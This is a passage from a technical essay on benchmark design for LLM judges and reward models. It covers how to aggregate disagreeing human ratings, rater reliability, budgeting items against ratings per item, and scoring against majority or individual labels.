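| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 59.2% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 39.4% | 97.0% |

Without the hard runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have overtaken Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-4o's deficit would have shrunk from almost nine points to less than half a point.

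An ordinary filter would probably have a smaller effect, because Sun and colleagues chose the hard runs for their difficulty. They returned 89 candidates to the main set, some because the raters' disagreement didn't reflect real difficulty, and deliberately included extra failures. Seventy percent of the hard runs are failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would tie with Claude Opus 4.8 on these runs, while lenient judges such as GPT-4o do especially badly. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) found the same general pattern earlier, in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*. The language models of the time were nearly perfect on items where people agreed and barely better than guessing on items where people were divided.

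A filtered benchmark therefore measures how well a model does on items that people easily agree on. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to catch obvious mistakes. But users will also send requests that raters would disagree on, and the filtered score doesn't measure how well the model handles those.

Testers can respond to disagreement by collecting more ratings. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), which covers AI-generated video, sent a video to additional raters if two raters differed by more than one point, or three raters by more than two. Each of these videos received at least four ratings, and the researchers averaged them all.

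### Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy

A majority vote treats all raters as equally reliable. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes that this works well when most raters are accurate and their accuracy is similar, but can fail when it varies a lot. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each rater's accuracy from the ratings, without an answer key.

Their method assumes every item has one true label, which nobody observes. It describes each rater m by a table of probabilities θₘ(j | k), the chance that the rater gives label j when the true label is k. The share of items whose true label is k is πₖ. The algorithm starts from a rough guess, such as the share of votes for each label, then alternates between two steps set out in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026).

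The first step estimates the labels. For each item i, the probability that the true label yᵢ is k is proportional to

πₖ × Πₘ θₘ(zᵢₘ | k)

where zᵢₘ is the label that rater m gave, and Πₘ means multiplying over all raters.

The second step estimates the raters, using those probabilities as fractional counts:

θₘ(j | k) = [sum of P(yᵢ = k) over the items that m labelled j] / [sum of P(yᵢ = k) over all the items that m labelled]

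It also resets πₖ to the average of P(yᵢ = k) over all items. The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the current estimates are that Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben and Cleo are each right 60% of the time, and A and B are equally common as true labels. Ana votes for A, and Ben and Cleo vote for B. If the true label is A, the chance of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it's B, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that the true label is A is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, even though B won the vote. In the second step, this item adds 0.8 of a correct answer to Ana's record and 0.2 each to Ben's and Cleo's.

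Some evidence suggests that this helps when the question has a right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a test with simulated raters in which Dawid and Skene's algorithm recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points when none of the raters was adversarial. A simulation suits the method because every item has a true label by construction. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) compared six models of this general kind on four datasets. They write that such models have proved better than majority voting at finding correct labels.

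The advantage depends on whether the raters behave as the model assumes. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example of each case. If a few experts work among many people who answer at random, majority vote loses the experts' answers among the random ones, while Dawid and Skene's method identifies the experts. But if there are two types of item and some raters are expert in only one, the method can give those raters too much weight on the other, and majority vote does better.

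The model also assumes that raters make mistakes independently. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses the method on panels of LLM judges, states this assumption and points out that a unanimous panel can be wrong. If ten raters who are each right 70% of the time all choose A, multiplying their individual odds gives about 4,800 to 1 for A. If all ten share misunderstandings and always answer alike, the odds should be only 7 to 3.

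A more basic problem arises when raters have different preferences. Suppose seven of ten raters like short answers and three like long ones. Every item pairs a short answer with a long one, in random order, and each rater always votes for the length they like. The algorithm will estimate that the seven are always right and the three always wrong, so it will even count a vote for the long answer from one of the three as evidence for the short one. It will assign the short answer a probability near 1 on every item, although the raters were split 70–30.

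An extension called GLAD gives each item a difficulty and sets the chance that rater m labels item i correctly to 1 / (1 + exp(−αₘβᵢ)), where αₘ is the rater's ability and βᵢ is higher for easier items. When βᵢ is close to 0, even a good rater has only about a 50% chance of being correct. GLAD can therefore attribute an even split among raters to a hard item instead of to bad raters, but it still assumes that one of the labels is correct.

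### How often would a new panel choose differently?

Whatever the rule, a new set of raters might produce a different label. For a majority vote between two options, the chance is easy to calculate. If a share p of the population prefers A, and K is odd, the majority of K randomly chosen raters prefers A with probability

Σ C(K, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than K/2

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j raters out of K. For three raters, this is p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

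| Share who prefer A | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

Three raters are usually enough when one label has a large majority, but on a close item they are little better than one. If opinion on an item splits 60–40, two separate panels of three would give it the same label only about 54% of the time.

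This puts a ceiling on accuracy. A model that always picks the response that most people prefer would score only 65% on such items against the majority of three raters. Unstable labels also shrink the differences between models. Suppose the label matches the population's preference with probability q, and the model does so independently with probability a. The model's expected score is

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

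With q = 0.65, a model that picks the popular response 90% of the time scores 62%, and one that picks it 70% of the time scores 56%, so a 20-point difference between the models shrinks to 6 points in their scores.

Some benchmarks use only one vote per item. PPE, introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), is built partly from 16,038 comparisons made by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. Its accuracy score leaves out ties. Frick and colleagues rely on the large number of votes to offset the noise in individual ones.

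That works better for some of their measures than for others. PPE also tests whether a reward model ranks 20 chatbots in the same order as people do. Each chatbot appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so the noise in single votes should largely average out. For accuracy on individual pairs, adding pairs makes the score more precise but doesn't raise the highest score a model can expect. If half the pairs in a benchmark split 60–40 and half split 90–10, the best possible model could expect to match 75% of single votes, or 81% of three-vote majorities. With one vote per pair, testers also can't tell which pairs were close.

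Nie and colleagues measured how often real labels change in SNLI and MNLI, two datasets that use the same three labels as *VariErr NLI* (implies, contradicts or neither). They collected 100 new ratings for each of 1,514 SNLI items and 1,599 MNLI items whose label rested on a majority of three out of five. The majority label changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. They re-rated only these narrow majorities, so the changes amount to about 4% and 5% of the full sets, which have roughly 10,000 items each.

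In one of their items, a person glides with a huge parachute, and raters judge whether it follows that the person is falling to safety. Three of the original five raters said yes. The new raters split evenly between "yes" and "neither", so no label had a majority.

In another item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and raters judged whether she is listening to music. The original vote was 3–2 for "yes", and the new vote was 93–7 for "neither". If only 7% of people favoured "yes", five raters would produce a majority for it about 0.3% of the time, so a few such majorities will occur by chance among thousands of items. But the new raters had to pass tests on easy items first, so random sampling may not explain all of the changes.

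### The reliability of an average

For numerical ratings, the corresponding measure of stability is reliability, the share of the variation in a label that would reappear with a fresh set of raters. Suppose each rating is the item's population average plus a random deviation. Let V be the variance of the population averages across items, and E the variance of the deviations. A single rating then has reliability r = V / (V + E). Averaging K independent ratings divides E by K, so the reliability becomes V / (V + E/K). Rewriting this in terms of r gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

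R = Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

If r = 0.3, the mean of three ratings has a reliability of 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56, and the mean of ten has a reliability of 3 / 3.7 = 0.81.

The reliability R of the mean of K ratings limits how strongly any model can correlate with that mean. Even a perfect model, which gives every item its population average, would have a correlation of √R, because no model can predict the random deviations that remain in the mean. With a single-rating reliability of r = 0.3, this ceiling is 0.75 for three raters and 0.90 for ten. A judge with a correlation of 0.70 is therefore close to the ceiling with three raters and well below it with ten. Dividing 0.70 by the ceiling estimates the judge's correlation with the population average, which is 0.93 with three raters and 0.78 with ten.

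These estimates are sensitive to r. If r were 0.2, the ceiling for three raters would be 0.65, and a judge at 0.70 would appear to exceed it. The value of r also depends on the items. Adding some obviously terrible responses increases V, which raises r even if the raters behave exactly as before. Testers should therefore estimate r on the kind of items they will use.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on WordSim-353, a dataset in which 13 people rate how similar two words are. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings for each of the 353 word pairs and compared the sets. Reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for means of 13, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts from the single-rating figure. They could also closely predict the reliability of larger panels from only two ratings per item in one of the new sets. A tester can therefore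 use a small pilot to decide how many raters to recruit.

The formula applies to means, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes. For those, a tester can collect a second set of ratings and measure how well the two sets of labels agree. The tester can also simulate a second set by resampling the existing ratings, but this generally works best with about 20 or more ratings per item.

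Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of single ratings alongside that of the pooled label. The two can differ greatly when people have different tastes. If single ratings have a reliability of r = 0.3, raters disagree a lot, yet the mean of 50 ratings would have a reliability of 0.96. A new group of 50 raters would produce nearly the same averages, but its members would disagree with each other just as much.

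Filtering can make these figures misleading. Wong and Paritosh cite a proof that kappa with squared-difference weights is equivalent to this kind of reliability, so the formula also applies to the kappas from *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The raw value of 0.489 gives a reliability of 0.74 for the mean of three ratings, and the filtered value of 0.878 gives 0.96. Three new raters judging the remaining pairs would be unlikely to reach 0.96, because nobody would have removed the outliers among their ratings. They might exceed 0.74, since the filter also removed pairs on which people were closely divided.

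## With a fixed budget, should one rate more items or collect more ratings per item?

Collecting more ratings per item makes each item's label more stable but leaves less money for other items. A tester who can afford 1,000 ratings might collect one for each of 1,000 items, or ten for each of 100. The better choice depends mostly on the evaluation measure. One rating per item is usually best for an average, such as how often a judge matches individual raters, but it can rank the wrong model first when the measure is a distance between two distributions of ratings.

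### Averages

Suppose testers give each rating a score of 1 if it matches the judge's verdict and 0 if it doesn't, and then average the scores. Let V be the variance between items, since the judge will match people more often on some items than on others. Let E be the variance between ratings of the same item. With N randomly chosen items and K independent ratings of each, the variance of the average is

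V/N + E/(NK)

Adding items shrinks both terms, while adding ratings per item shrinks only the second. With a fixed budget of B = N × K ratings, the formula becomes (KV + E)/B. This grows with K, so K = 1 is best.

If V = 0.05 and E = 0.20, which would fit a judge that matches about half of all ratings, then with 1,000 ratings the standard error of the average is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.016 at one rating per item (K = 1) and √(0.70/1,000) = 0.026 at ten (K = 10). With ten ratings per item, a tester would need 2,800 ratings to get the precision of 1,000 single ones.

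*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in real ratings. Professional translators had marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, with three translators rating each item. The researchers repeatedly sampled small studies from these ratings and checked whether a second study would rank systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. Rating n documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each.

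Riley and colleagues had only three ratings per item, so they couldn't test larger panels. They also warn that their result may not hold for raters with less expertise. According to the formula, though, noisier raters make every design less precise without changing the best K.

The best K does change if items cost money. If preparing an item costs as much as c ratings, N items with K ratings each cost as much as N(c + K) ratings. The variance for a given cost is then lowest at

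K = √(cE/V)

With the same V and E, and an item that costs as much as four ratings, the best K is √(4 × 0.20/0.05) = 4. With a budget worth 1,000 ratings, halving or doubling K raises the standard error only from 0.028 to 0.030. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* treats items as cheap (a call to a model) and raters as expensive. That assumption fits most chatbot responses, but not questions that a specialist has to write.

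The formula also assumes that ratings are independent, which isn't true when one person rates many items. The textbook chapter adds a term for raters' leanings towards particular models, which shrinks with more raters but not with more items. Suppose these leanings account for 0.01 of the 0.20. The standard error is then 0.060 if three people share the 1,000 single ratings, and 0.018 if 100 people do. So a tester who collects one rating per item should still recruit many raters.

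### Accuracy against a majority label

When testers pool ratings into a majority label, changing K also changes the labels, so the formula for averages isn't enough to answer the question. For example, two reward models might choose different responses on 10% of pairs, with the better model always choosing the response that most people prefer when they differ. The table gives the expected gap in their accuracy, in standard errors, for a budget of 1,000 ratings.

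| Raters per pair | Pairs | People split 60–40 | People split 80–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 333 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 11 | 91 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Extra raters make each label more reliable, but in this example having fewer pairs matters more. The loss of pairs matters most when people largely agree, because the second and third raters then mostly repeat the first. Single ratings lower the scores of good models, which is a problem when measuring how good one model is, but much less of a problem when finding the better of two.

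Training data is different, because a model can learn from wrong labels. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled amounts of label noise to a dataset of handwritten digits. As the noise increased, relabelling existing examples became more valuable than labelling new ones.

### Distances between distributions

Comparing a model's spread of answers with people's requires estimating the share of each answer for every item, and a single rating is a very poor estimate of a share. If two identical sources each answer A half the time and B half the time, and each is sampled once, they match half the time, giving a distance of 0, and differ half the time, giving a distance of 2 (using total variation without the ½). The average distance is therefore 1.0, even though the sources are identical. It falls to 0.35 with ten samples from each source and to 0.11 with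 100. Adding items doesn't reduce this error, because the average over a million such items with one rating each from both sources would still be about 1.0.

This error can reverse a ranking. Take the earlier prompt, for which 70% of people prefer response A, and the two judges that always say A or say A 70% of the time. If the testers collect K ratings and run each judge K times, the average distances are:

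| K | Judge that always says A | Judge that says A 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The second judge's true distance is 0, but with one or two ratings per item it looks worse than the judge that never varies.

### The *Forest vs Tree* simulations

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulation to look for the best number of items (N) and ratings per item (K) for several measures. They fitted a statistical model to each of five datasets to generate as many items and ratings as they liked. For each item, the simulator produces K human ratings and K answers from each of two models. Model A draws answers from the same distribution as the people, so it is as good as a model can be. Model B draws from a distribution the researchers altered by a chosen amount.

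The simulator then calculates a p-value, roughly the chance of seeing such a large gap between A and B if they were equally good. Since A really is better, a good design should give a low p-value. The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and looked for the smallest that brought the p-value to 0.05 or below.

One dataset contains comments rated for toxicity, another contains text rated for offensiveness (D3code), and a third contains chatbot conversations rated for safety (DICES). The other two come from questions about job-related tweets. The measures are accuracy, total variation, KL divergence and "wins", the share of items on which one model is closer to the human ratings than the other. The main results use a disturbance of 0.3. Each cell gives the smallest sufficient budget, followed in brackets by the K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget.

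| Dataset (options) | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (200) |
| DICES (3) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (20) | 1,000 (300) |
| D3code (2) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) | 2,500 (60) | 1,000 (100) |
| JobsQ1 (5) | 250 (1) | 250 (40) | 250 (1) | 250 (1) |
| JobsQ3 (12) | 500 (100) | 250 (240) | 500 (80) | 500 (500) |

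On the toxicity data, accuracy needs 2,500 ratings, one for each of 2,500 comments. Total variation needs only 1,000 ratings but works best with 120 for each of about eight comments.

According to the paper's abstract, the smallest budget "almost always" came with more than ten ratings per item. This refers to the measure that needed the smallest budget on each dataset, which was total variation, alone or tied, on all five. In the blog post *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) used this finding to advise that testers often need more than ten raters per item, and the news site The Decoder reported that the usual three to five often aren't enough. But for accuracy, the most common measure for reward models, the best number of ratings per item was 1 or 2 on four of the five datasets. Korn and Welty also write that adding items is generally better for accuracy, though people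 who repeat the number ten can easily leave this out.

The exception is JobsQ3, which has 12 options. Pandita and colleagues also simulated datasets in which one option tends to be more popular than the rest. In these, the best K for accuracy was 1 with two options, 2 with three, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. When raters have many options, one rating often misses the most popular answer. This is less of a concern for preference comparisons, which usually have two or three options.

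A further simulation on the toxicity data shows what happens between the extremes. With a budget of 2,500 ratings, model A came out ahead of model B in the following shares of runs:

| Ratings per item | Items | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 50 | 50 | 48% | 80% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
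| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

Both measures start at the same value because, with one human rating and one model answer, they depend only on whether the two match. Accuracy then gets steadily worse, probably in part because ties become common when there are few items. Total variation also gets worse at first, and at 250 ratings per item it is only slightly better than where it started. Going from one rating per item to five would have made the results worse on both measures. The single-rating design does well here because model B's errors also make it match people less often, but it would do badly against a judge that always gives the majority's answer.

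I would not copy the largest values of K, the number of ratings per item, because they leave so few items. For JobsQ3, the best design for total variation has 240 ratings of a single tweet. One item can be enough in a simulation that damages model B in the same random way on every item, but real models might differ on coding prompts and hardly at all on poems. If two models differ on 10% of items, a random set of eight items has a 43% chance of including none of those on which they differ.

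The best K also depends on what the tester wants to know. In the same simulations, the confidence interval for the gap in total variation was narrowest with one to eight ratings per item. On the toxicity data with 1,000 ratings, the interval was narrowest at K = 5, while the p-value was lowest at K = 120. Raising K tends to widen the gap between the models, which makes it easier to detect but leaves its size less certain.

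Pandita and colleagues have not checked these predictions by collecting new ratings, which they say was beyond their lab's budget. They also did not explore other kinds of model error.

### Numerical scores

Extra ratings per item can matter a lot when testers take the absolute error between an item's average human rating and the model's average answer. Suppose ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each item. Model A's answers have the same distribution as the human ratings, and model B's have that distribution shifted by 0.05. With one human rating and one answer from each model per item, the average error is 0.226 for A and 0.229 for B, so the shift barely changes the error. With 32 human ratings and 32 answers from each model per item, the average errors are 0.040 and 0.058.

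Adding ratings per item helps less once the noise in the averages has fallen to about the size of the shift. In this example, this happens at about K = 2 × (0.2/0.05)² = 32 ratings per item. Halving the shift would raise K to 128, so testers need more ratings per item to separate models that are nearly equal.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* found this pattern in simulations based on seven datasets, mostly of offensive or abusive language. The researchers shifted each of model B's item averages by a random amount up to a set limit. With a limit of 0.1, K = 100 gave the lowest p-value on six of the seven datasets, whether the metric was absolute error, wins or a distance between distributions. The smallest sufficient budgets for absolute error ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 ratings. With a limit of 0.2, they fell to between 200 and 10,000, and the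 best K ranged from 1 to 100.

The researchers conclude that wins, unlike the other two measures, work better with more items and fewer ratings of each. They reason that a small change in two models' errors often leaves the same model ahead on an item, so extra ratings don't change the count. The results only partly support this conclusion. On the toxicity data, the best K with the larger shifts was 5 for wins and 50 for absolute error, but with the smaller shifts it was 100 for both.

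### When the same people rate many items

Both sets of simulations assume that each rating comes from a new person, but in practice a strict rater is strict on every item they see. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings along with the raters' identities.

Their toxicity data came from people who each rated batches of 20 comments. With accuracy as the metric, the researchers needed 500 ratings when they drew raters separately for each comment and 2,500 when they kept the batches together, which preserved differences between raters. The best number of ratings per comment (K) was 1 in both cases. With the average difference in shares as the metric, keeping the batches together raised the required budget from 500 to 1,000 ratings and the best K from 9 to 20.

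In the DICES dataset, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. Smaller differences between models were much harder to detect when the researchers used the same raters for every conversation than when they drew raters separately for each one. After they randomly altered 20% of model B's answers, detecting the difference with accuracy as the metric took 25,000 ratings with separately drawn raters, but even 50,000 weren't enough with the same raters throughout.

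These simulations also give the clearest evidence against a general rule of one rating per item for accuracy. With 30% of model B's answers altered, the best K for accuracy was 40 on DICES and 100 on D3code, compared with 1 and 2 in *Forest vs Tree*. One likely reason is that the budgets were larger, at 5,000 and 10,000 ratings, so even these values of K left 125 and 100 items. Another is that the simulated models also answer K times, and the simulator takes their most common answer. As K grows, model A's most common answer settles on the one most people give, so A's accuracy improves along with the human labels.

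### Models that give one fixed answer

A reward model gives a response essentially the same score every time, and many testers run an LLM judge only once per item. Collecting more human ratings doesn't make these verdicts less noisy, so simulations that draw K answers from each model probably overstate the value of a large K for such models. The majority-label table above assumes fixed choices, and in that table one rating per pair works best.

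Testers can sometimes avoid a large K by choosing a different measure. If two models give an item the scores a and b, and a person rates it z, the difference between their squared errors is

(a − z)² − (b − z)² = a² − b² − 2z(a − b)

The difference between the models' squared errors is linear in the rating z, so averaging an item's ratings first gives the same result as computing the difference for each rating and then averaging. The gap between the models is therefore an ordinary average, and one rating per item is best if items are free. This doesn't hold for absolute error.

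A similar method works for probabilities. For each rating, the tester records −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the option the rater chose. The average over many ratings is the cross-entropy, which ranks models in the same order as KL divergence. If 70% of people prefer response A, a reward model that gives A a 70% chance has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 95% has an average loss of 0.93. One rating per pair, over many such pairs, is enough to tell the two models apart. But the tester can't work out from single ratings how far the better model is from perfect, because that depends on how divided people are on each item.

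*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used the same kind of loss on a related problem, predicting how a panel of people would label emotions in dialogue. Spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items at all 15 budget settings, and the difference was significant at 14. Extra votes on the same item had diminishing value. In one dataset, the first additional vote reduced the loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221.

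### Planning the budget

A small pilot with two ratings per item is enough to estimate E and V in the formula for averages. E is half the average squared difference between the two ratings. The variance of the item averages is V + E/2, so subtracting E/2 gives V. If the average squared difference is 0.40 and the item averages have a variance of 0.15, then E = 0.20 and V = 0.05, as in the first example.

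The pilot may also show that the total budget is too small, however the tester divides it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) concludes that many comparisons of generative models would need far more ratings than researchers usually collect. Having enough items is especially important when each item gets few ratings, as *AltRA-Test* (2026) also found for a test of whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators.

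The number of ratings, K, can vary by item. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* describes a method that queries an LLM judge more often about the responses whose scores vary most. On HelpSteer2, this reduced the largest error in any response's estimated score compared with splitting the queries equally. The same idea could apply to human raters if the tester needs a reliable score for every response.

A sensible compromise for a tester who mainly wants an average is to have most items rated once and a random subset rated twice. With 1,000 ratings, the tester could cover 900 items and have 100 of them rated twice. In the first example, this would raise the standard error only from 0.0158 to 0.0163, and the tester could use the items rated twice to estimate how much people disagree.

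## Should a model be scored against the majority or against individual raters?

Suppose ten people rate each item. A tester can count how often the model matches the majority's choice, or compare the model with each of the ten people separately and average the results. Under both methods, a model scores highest by siding with the majority on every item, because no other verdict matches more raters. But the two methods penalize misses differently, and that can change which model ranks first. To reward a model for reproducing the split among raters, testers need soft labels.

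### How the two scores are related

Take an item on which a share p of people hold the majority view. A model that sides with the majority agrees with a randomly chosen rater with probability p, and a model that sides with the minority does so with probability 1 − p. The difference, 2p − 1, is the majority's margin. Against individual raters, then, a model loses 0.8 of an item for missing the majority on a 90–10 split and only 0.1 for missing it on a 55–45 split. Against the majority label it loses a full item either way. Over N items,

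individual score = (average of p) − (sum of the margins on the items the model missed) / N

Suppose a test has 50 clear items, on which people split 90–10, and 50 divided ones, on which they split 55–45.

| | Model X | Model Y | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the majority on clear items | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Sides with the majority on divided items | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
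| Score against the majority | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Score against individual raters | 69.5% | 63.5% | 72.5% |

Y scores ten points higher than X against the majority but six points lower against individual raters. The maximum possible score against individual raters is 72.5%. X misses 30 divided items, which puts it 30 × 0.1 = 3 points below that maximum. Y misses ten clear items and ten divided ones, which puts it 8 + 1 = 9 points below.

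The table assumes the tester knows what the majority of the whole population thinks. With a panel of K raters, a miss lowers the score on that item by 2M − 1 on average, where M is the chance that the panel's majority matches the population's. This equals the margin when K = 1 and approaches 1 as K grows. With three raters, missing a clear item lowers the score by 0.94 and missing a divided one by 0.15, so X still leads, by about 73% to 66%. Y doesn't catch up until the panel has about 45 raters. A tester who reports agreement with the majority of three ratings per item therefore still gives divided items much less weight than clear ones.

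Scoring against the majority of even a small panel can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 90% of people say yes to 35% of the items, and 30% say yes to the rest. A classifier that always says yes agrees with 51% of individual ratings, and one that always says no agrees with 49%. Against the majority of three raters, the classifier that always says yes scores 48%, and the one that always says no scores 52%.

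### The case for the majority

The majority is a good reference when a question has one right answer, raters are right more often than not, and they make their mistakes independently. In that case, there is no benefit in a model matching an individual rater's mistakes. Resnick and colleagues simulate a classifier that is right 99% of the time and raters who are wrong on 20% of positive items and 30% of negative ones. The classifier agrees with a single rater only 74% of the time and with the majority of five raters 88% of the time. Both scores underestimate the classifier's accuracy, but the majority score is much closer.

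*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) also defines the correct answer as the one most potential raters would choose, but it shows that testers can find the better model without taking a majority vote on each item. Rater errors that don't depend on which model is right shrink the measured gap between two models, but the better one stays ahead. Dorner and Hardt prove that for two-option tasks and a large enough budget, a tester is most likely to pick the better model by collecting one rating on each of many items. They found the same result for smaller budgets by checking nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically.

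Their proof assumes that raters make no more mistakes on items where only the better model is right than on items where only the worse one is. Models X and Y can violate this assumption. Suppose the majority is right about all 100 items, and Y gets right the 20 divided items that X gets right, plus 20 more. Y alone is then right on 20 items, about which 45% of raters are wrong. X alone is right on ten, about which only 10% of raters are wrong. Individual ratings put Y behind by 10 × 0.8 − 20 × 0.1 = 6 points, although Y is really ten points better, and collecting more single ratings would only make the tester surer of the wrong answer. A large panel per item would fix this. But if the ratings are opinions, the large panel picks the model that fewer people agree with. The right choice therefore depends on whether the 45% are mistaken, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

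*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes a set of comparisons between summaries of online posts. Researchers who rated the summaries agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the increase may come from raters deferring to each other, but it still suggests that they would change many of their first verdicts on a second look.

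In the same dataset, 22 raters split 11–11 on two summaries of a post about a road trip across the US. One more rater would decide the majority label, and each model would then get full credit or none for the pair. Against the individual raters, every model scores 50% on this pair, whichever summary it picks. The individual score seems fairer here, unless a closer reading shows that one summary is better.

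### Scoring against one rater at a time

Resnick and colleagues argue that scoring against individuals should be the usual practice. They start from what a score is for, which is to estimate how useful a model's verdicts will be to the people they affect. In what they call the subjective utility model, every rating is a valid judgement, and the value of a verdict depends on how many people share it:

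utility = Σ over items, Σ over options, of score(verdict, option) × share of people who choose that option

A single randomly drawn rating per item gives an unbiased estimate of the share of people who agree with the model, since each option is drawn in proportion to how many people choose it. With several ratings per item, the tester scores the model against each one and averages the scores, which reduces the noise without adding bias. Scoring against the majority vote adds bias. If 60% of people consider each comment in a collection offensive, a model that flags every comment agrees with 60% of people, yet its score against the majority approaches 100% as the panel grows.

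Not every task fits this model, so Resnick and colleagues ask whether the task has an objective answer, and whether a mistake does the same harm on an obvious item as on a borderline one. (They call equal harm "equanimity".) Their advice is as follows:

| Task | Reference they recommend |
|---|---|
| No objective answer | Individual raters |
| Objective answer, obvious mistakes do more harm | Individual raters, as a practical choice |
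| Objective answer, all mistakes do equal harm | The true answer, such as a biopsy result |

So the case for scoring against the majority is limited to the tasks in the last row whose true answer nobody can obtain. Resnick and colleagues think such tasks are uncommon, and show that even for these a bigger panel isn't guaranteed to be better. In an example they constructed, the better of two classifiers scores higher than the other against single raters but lower against panels of three. The differences are less than 0.1 and 0.2 points respectively, so the example shows that such a reversal is possible but gives little reason to expect it.

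Resnick and colleagues' advice for the second row is the least convincing. Scoring against individuals penalizes mistakes in proportion to the margin, so missing a 90–10 item counts eight times as much as missing a 55–45 one. They chose this weighting because testers can measure it directly from ratings, and they accept that others are possible. For a reward model, this weighting could be backwards. Suppose a response contains a false claim that only 55% of raters notice. A reward model that misses the claim receives a small penalty, even though users are also likely to miss it and may act on it. If only 45% of raters notice, both scoring methods reward the model for missing the error, and testers need an expert or a fact-check.

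Even when the ratings are opinions, the utility model makes assumptions that may be false. It assumes that each rating is what the rater really thinks, though Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that careless clicks can bias the score. It also assumes that the raters resemble the people the system will affect, and that each rater should count equally. Equal weight is doubtful for hate speech, because the group a statement targets may be a small fraction of the raters, as Fleisig, Abebe and Klein point out in *When the Majority is Wrong*. Averaging over individuals then hardly helps that group. If it makes up 10% of raters and only its members object, a model that lets the statement through scores 90% against individuals, compared with 100% against the majority.

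Individual scoring works best when each rater stands for a person the system will serve and the stakes are similar for all of them. If a chatbot company recruits raters from among its own users to say which of two replies they would rather receive, model X's 69.5% has a plain meaning. It is how often a user would agree with X's choice. A reader also needs the ceiling of 72.5%, without which 69.5% looks like a mediocre result. (Resnick and colleagues also express scores as a number of human raters, which they call rater equivalence.)

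The ceiling applies only to a model that gives everyone the same verdict. A model with information about the individual rater can exceed it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on the preferences of individual users, and the best ones reach 70–75% without any information about the user. An oracle that receives the user's own criteria reaches 98–99%. Its task is easy because those criteria come from the benchmark's answer key, but the gap indicates how much of users' preferences a general-purpose model can't predict without information about them. Majority labels would hide this gap. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that a reward model trained on pooled preferences can't distinguish unanimous items from evenly split ones.

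### Correcting the score for rater error

If disagreement is pure error, a tester can score the model against individual raters and then correct for their mistakes. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assume that the raters' error rate is known and that their errors are independent of the model's. If the model is right with probability a and the rater is wrong with probability e, they agree with probability a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e on a two-option task. Solving for a gives

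a = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − 2e)

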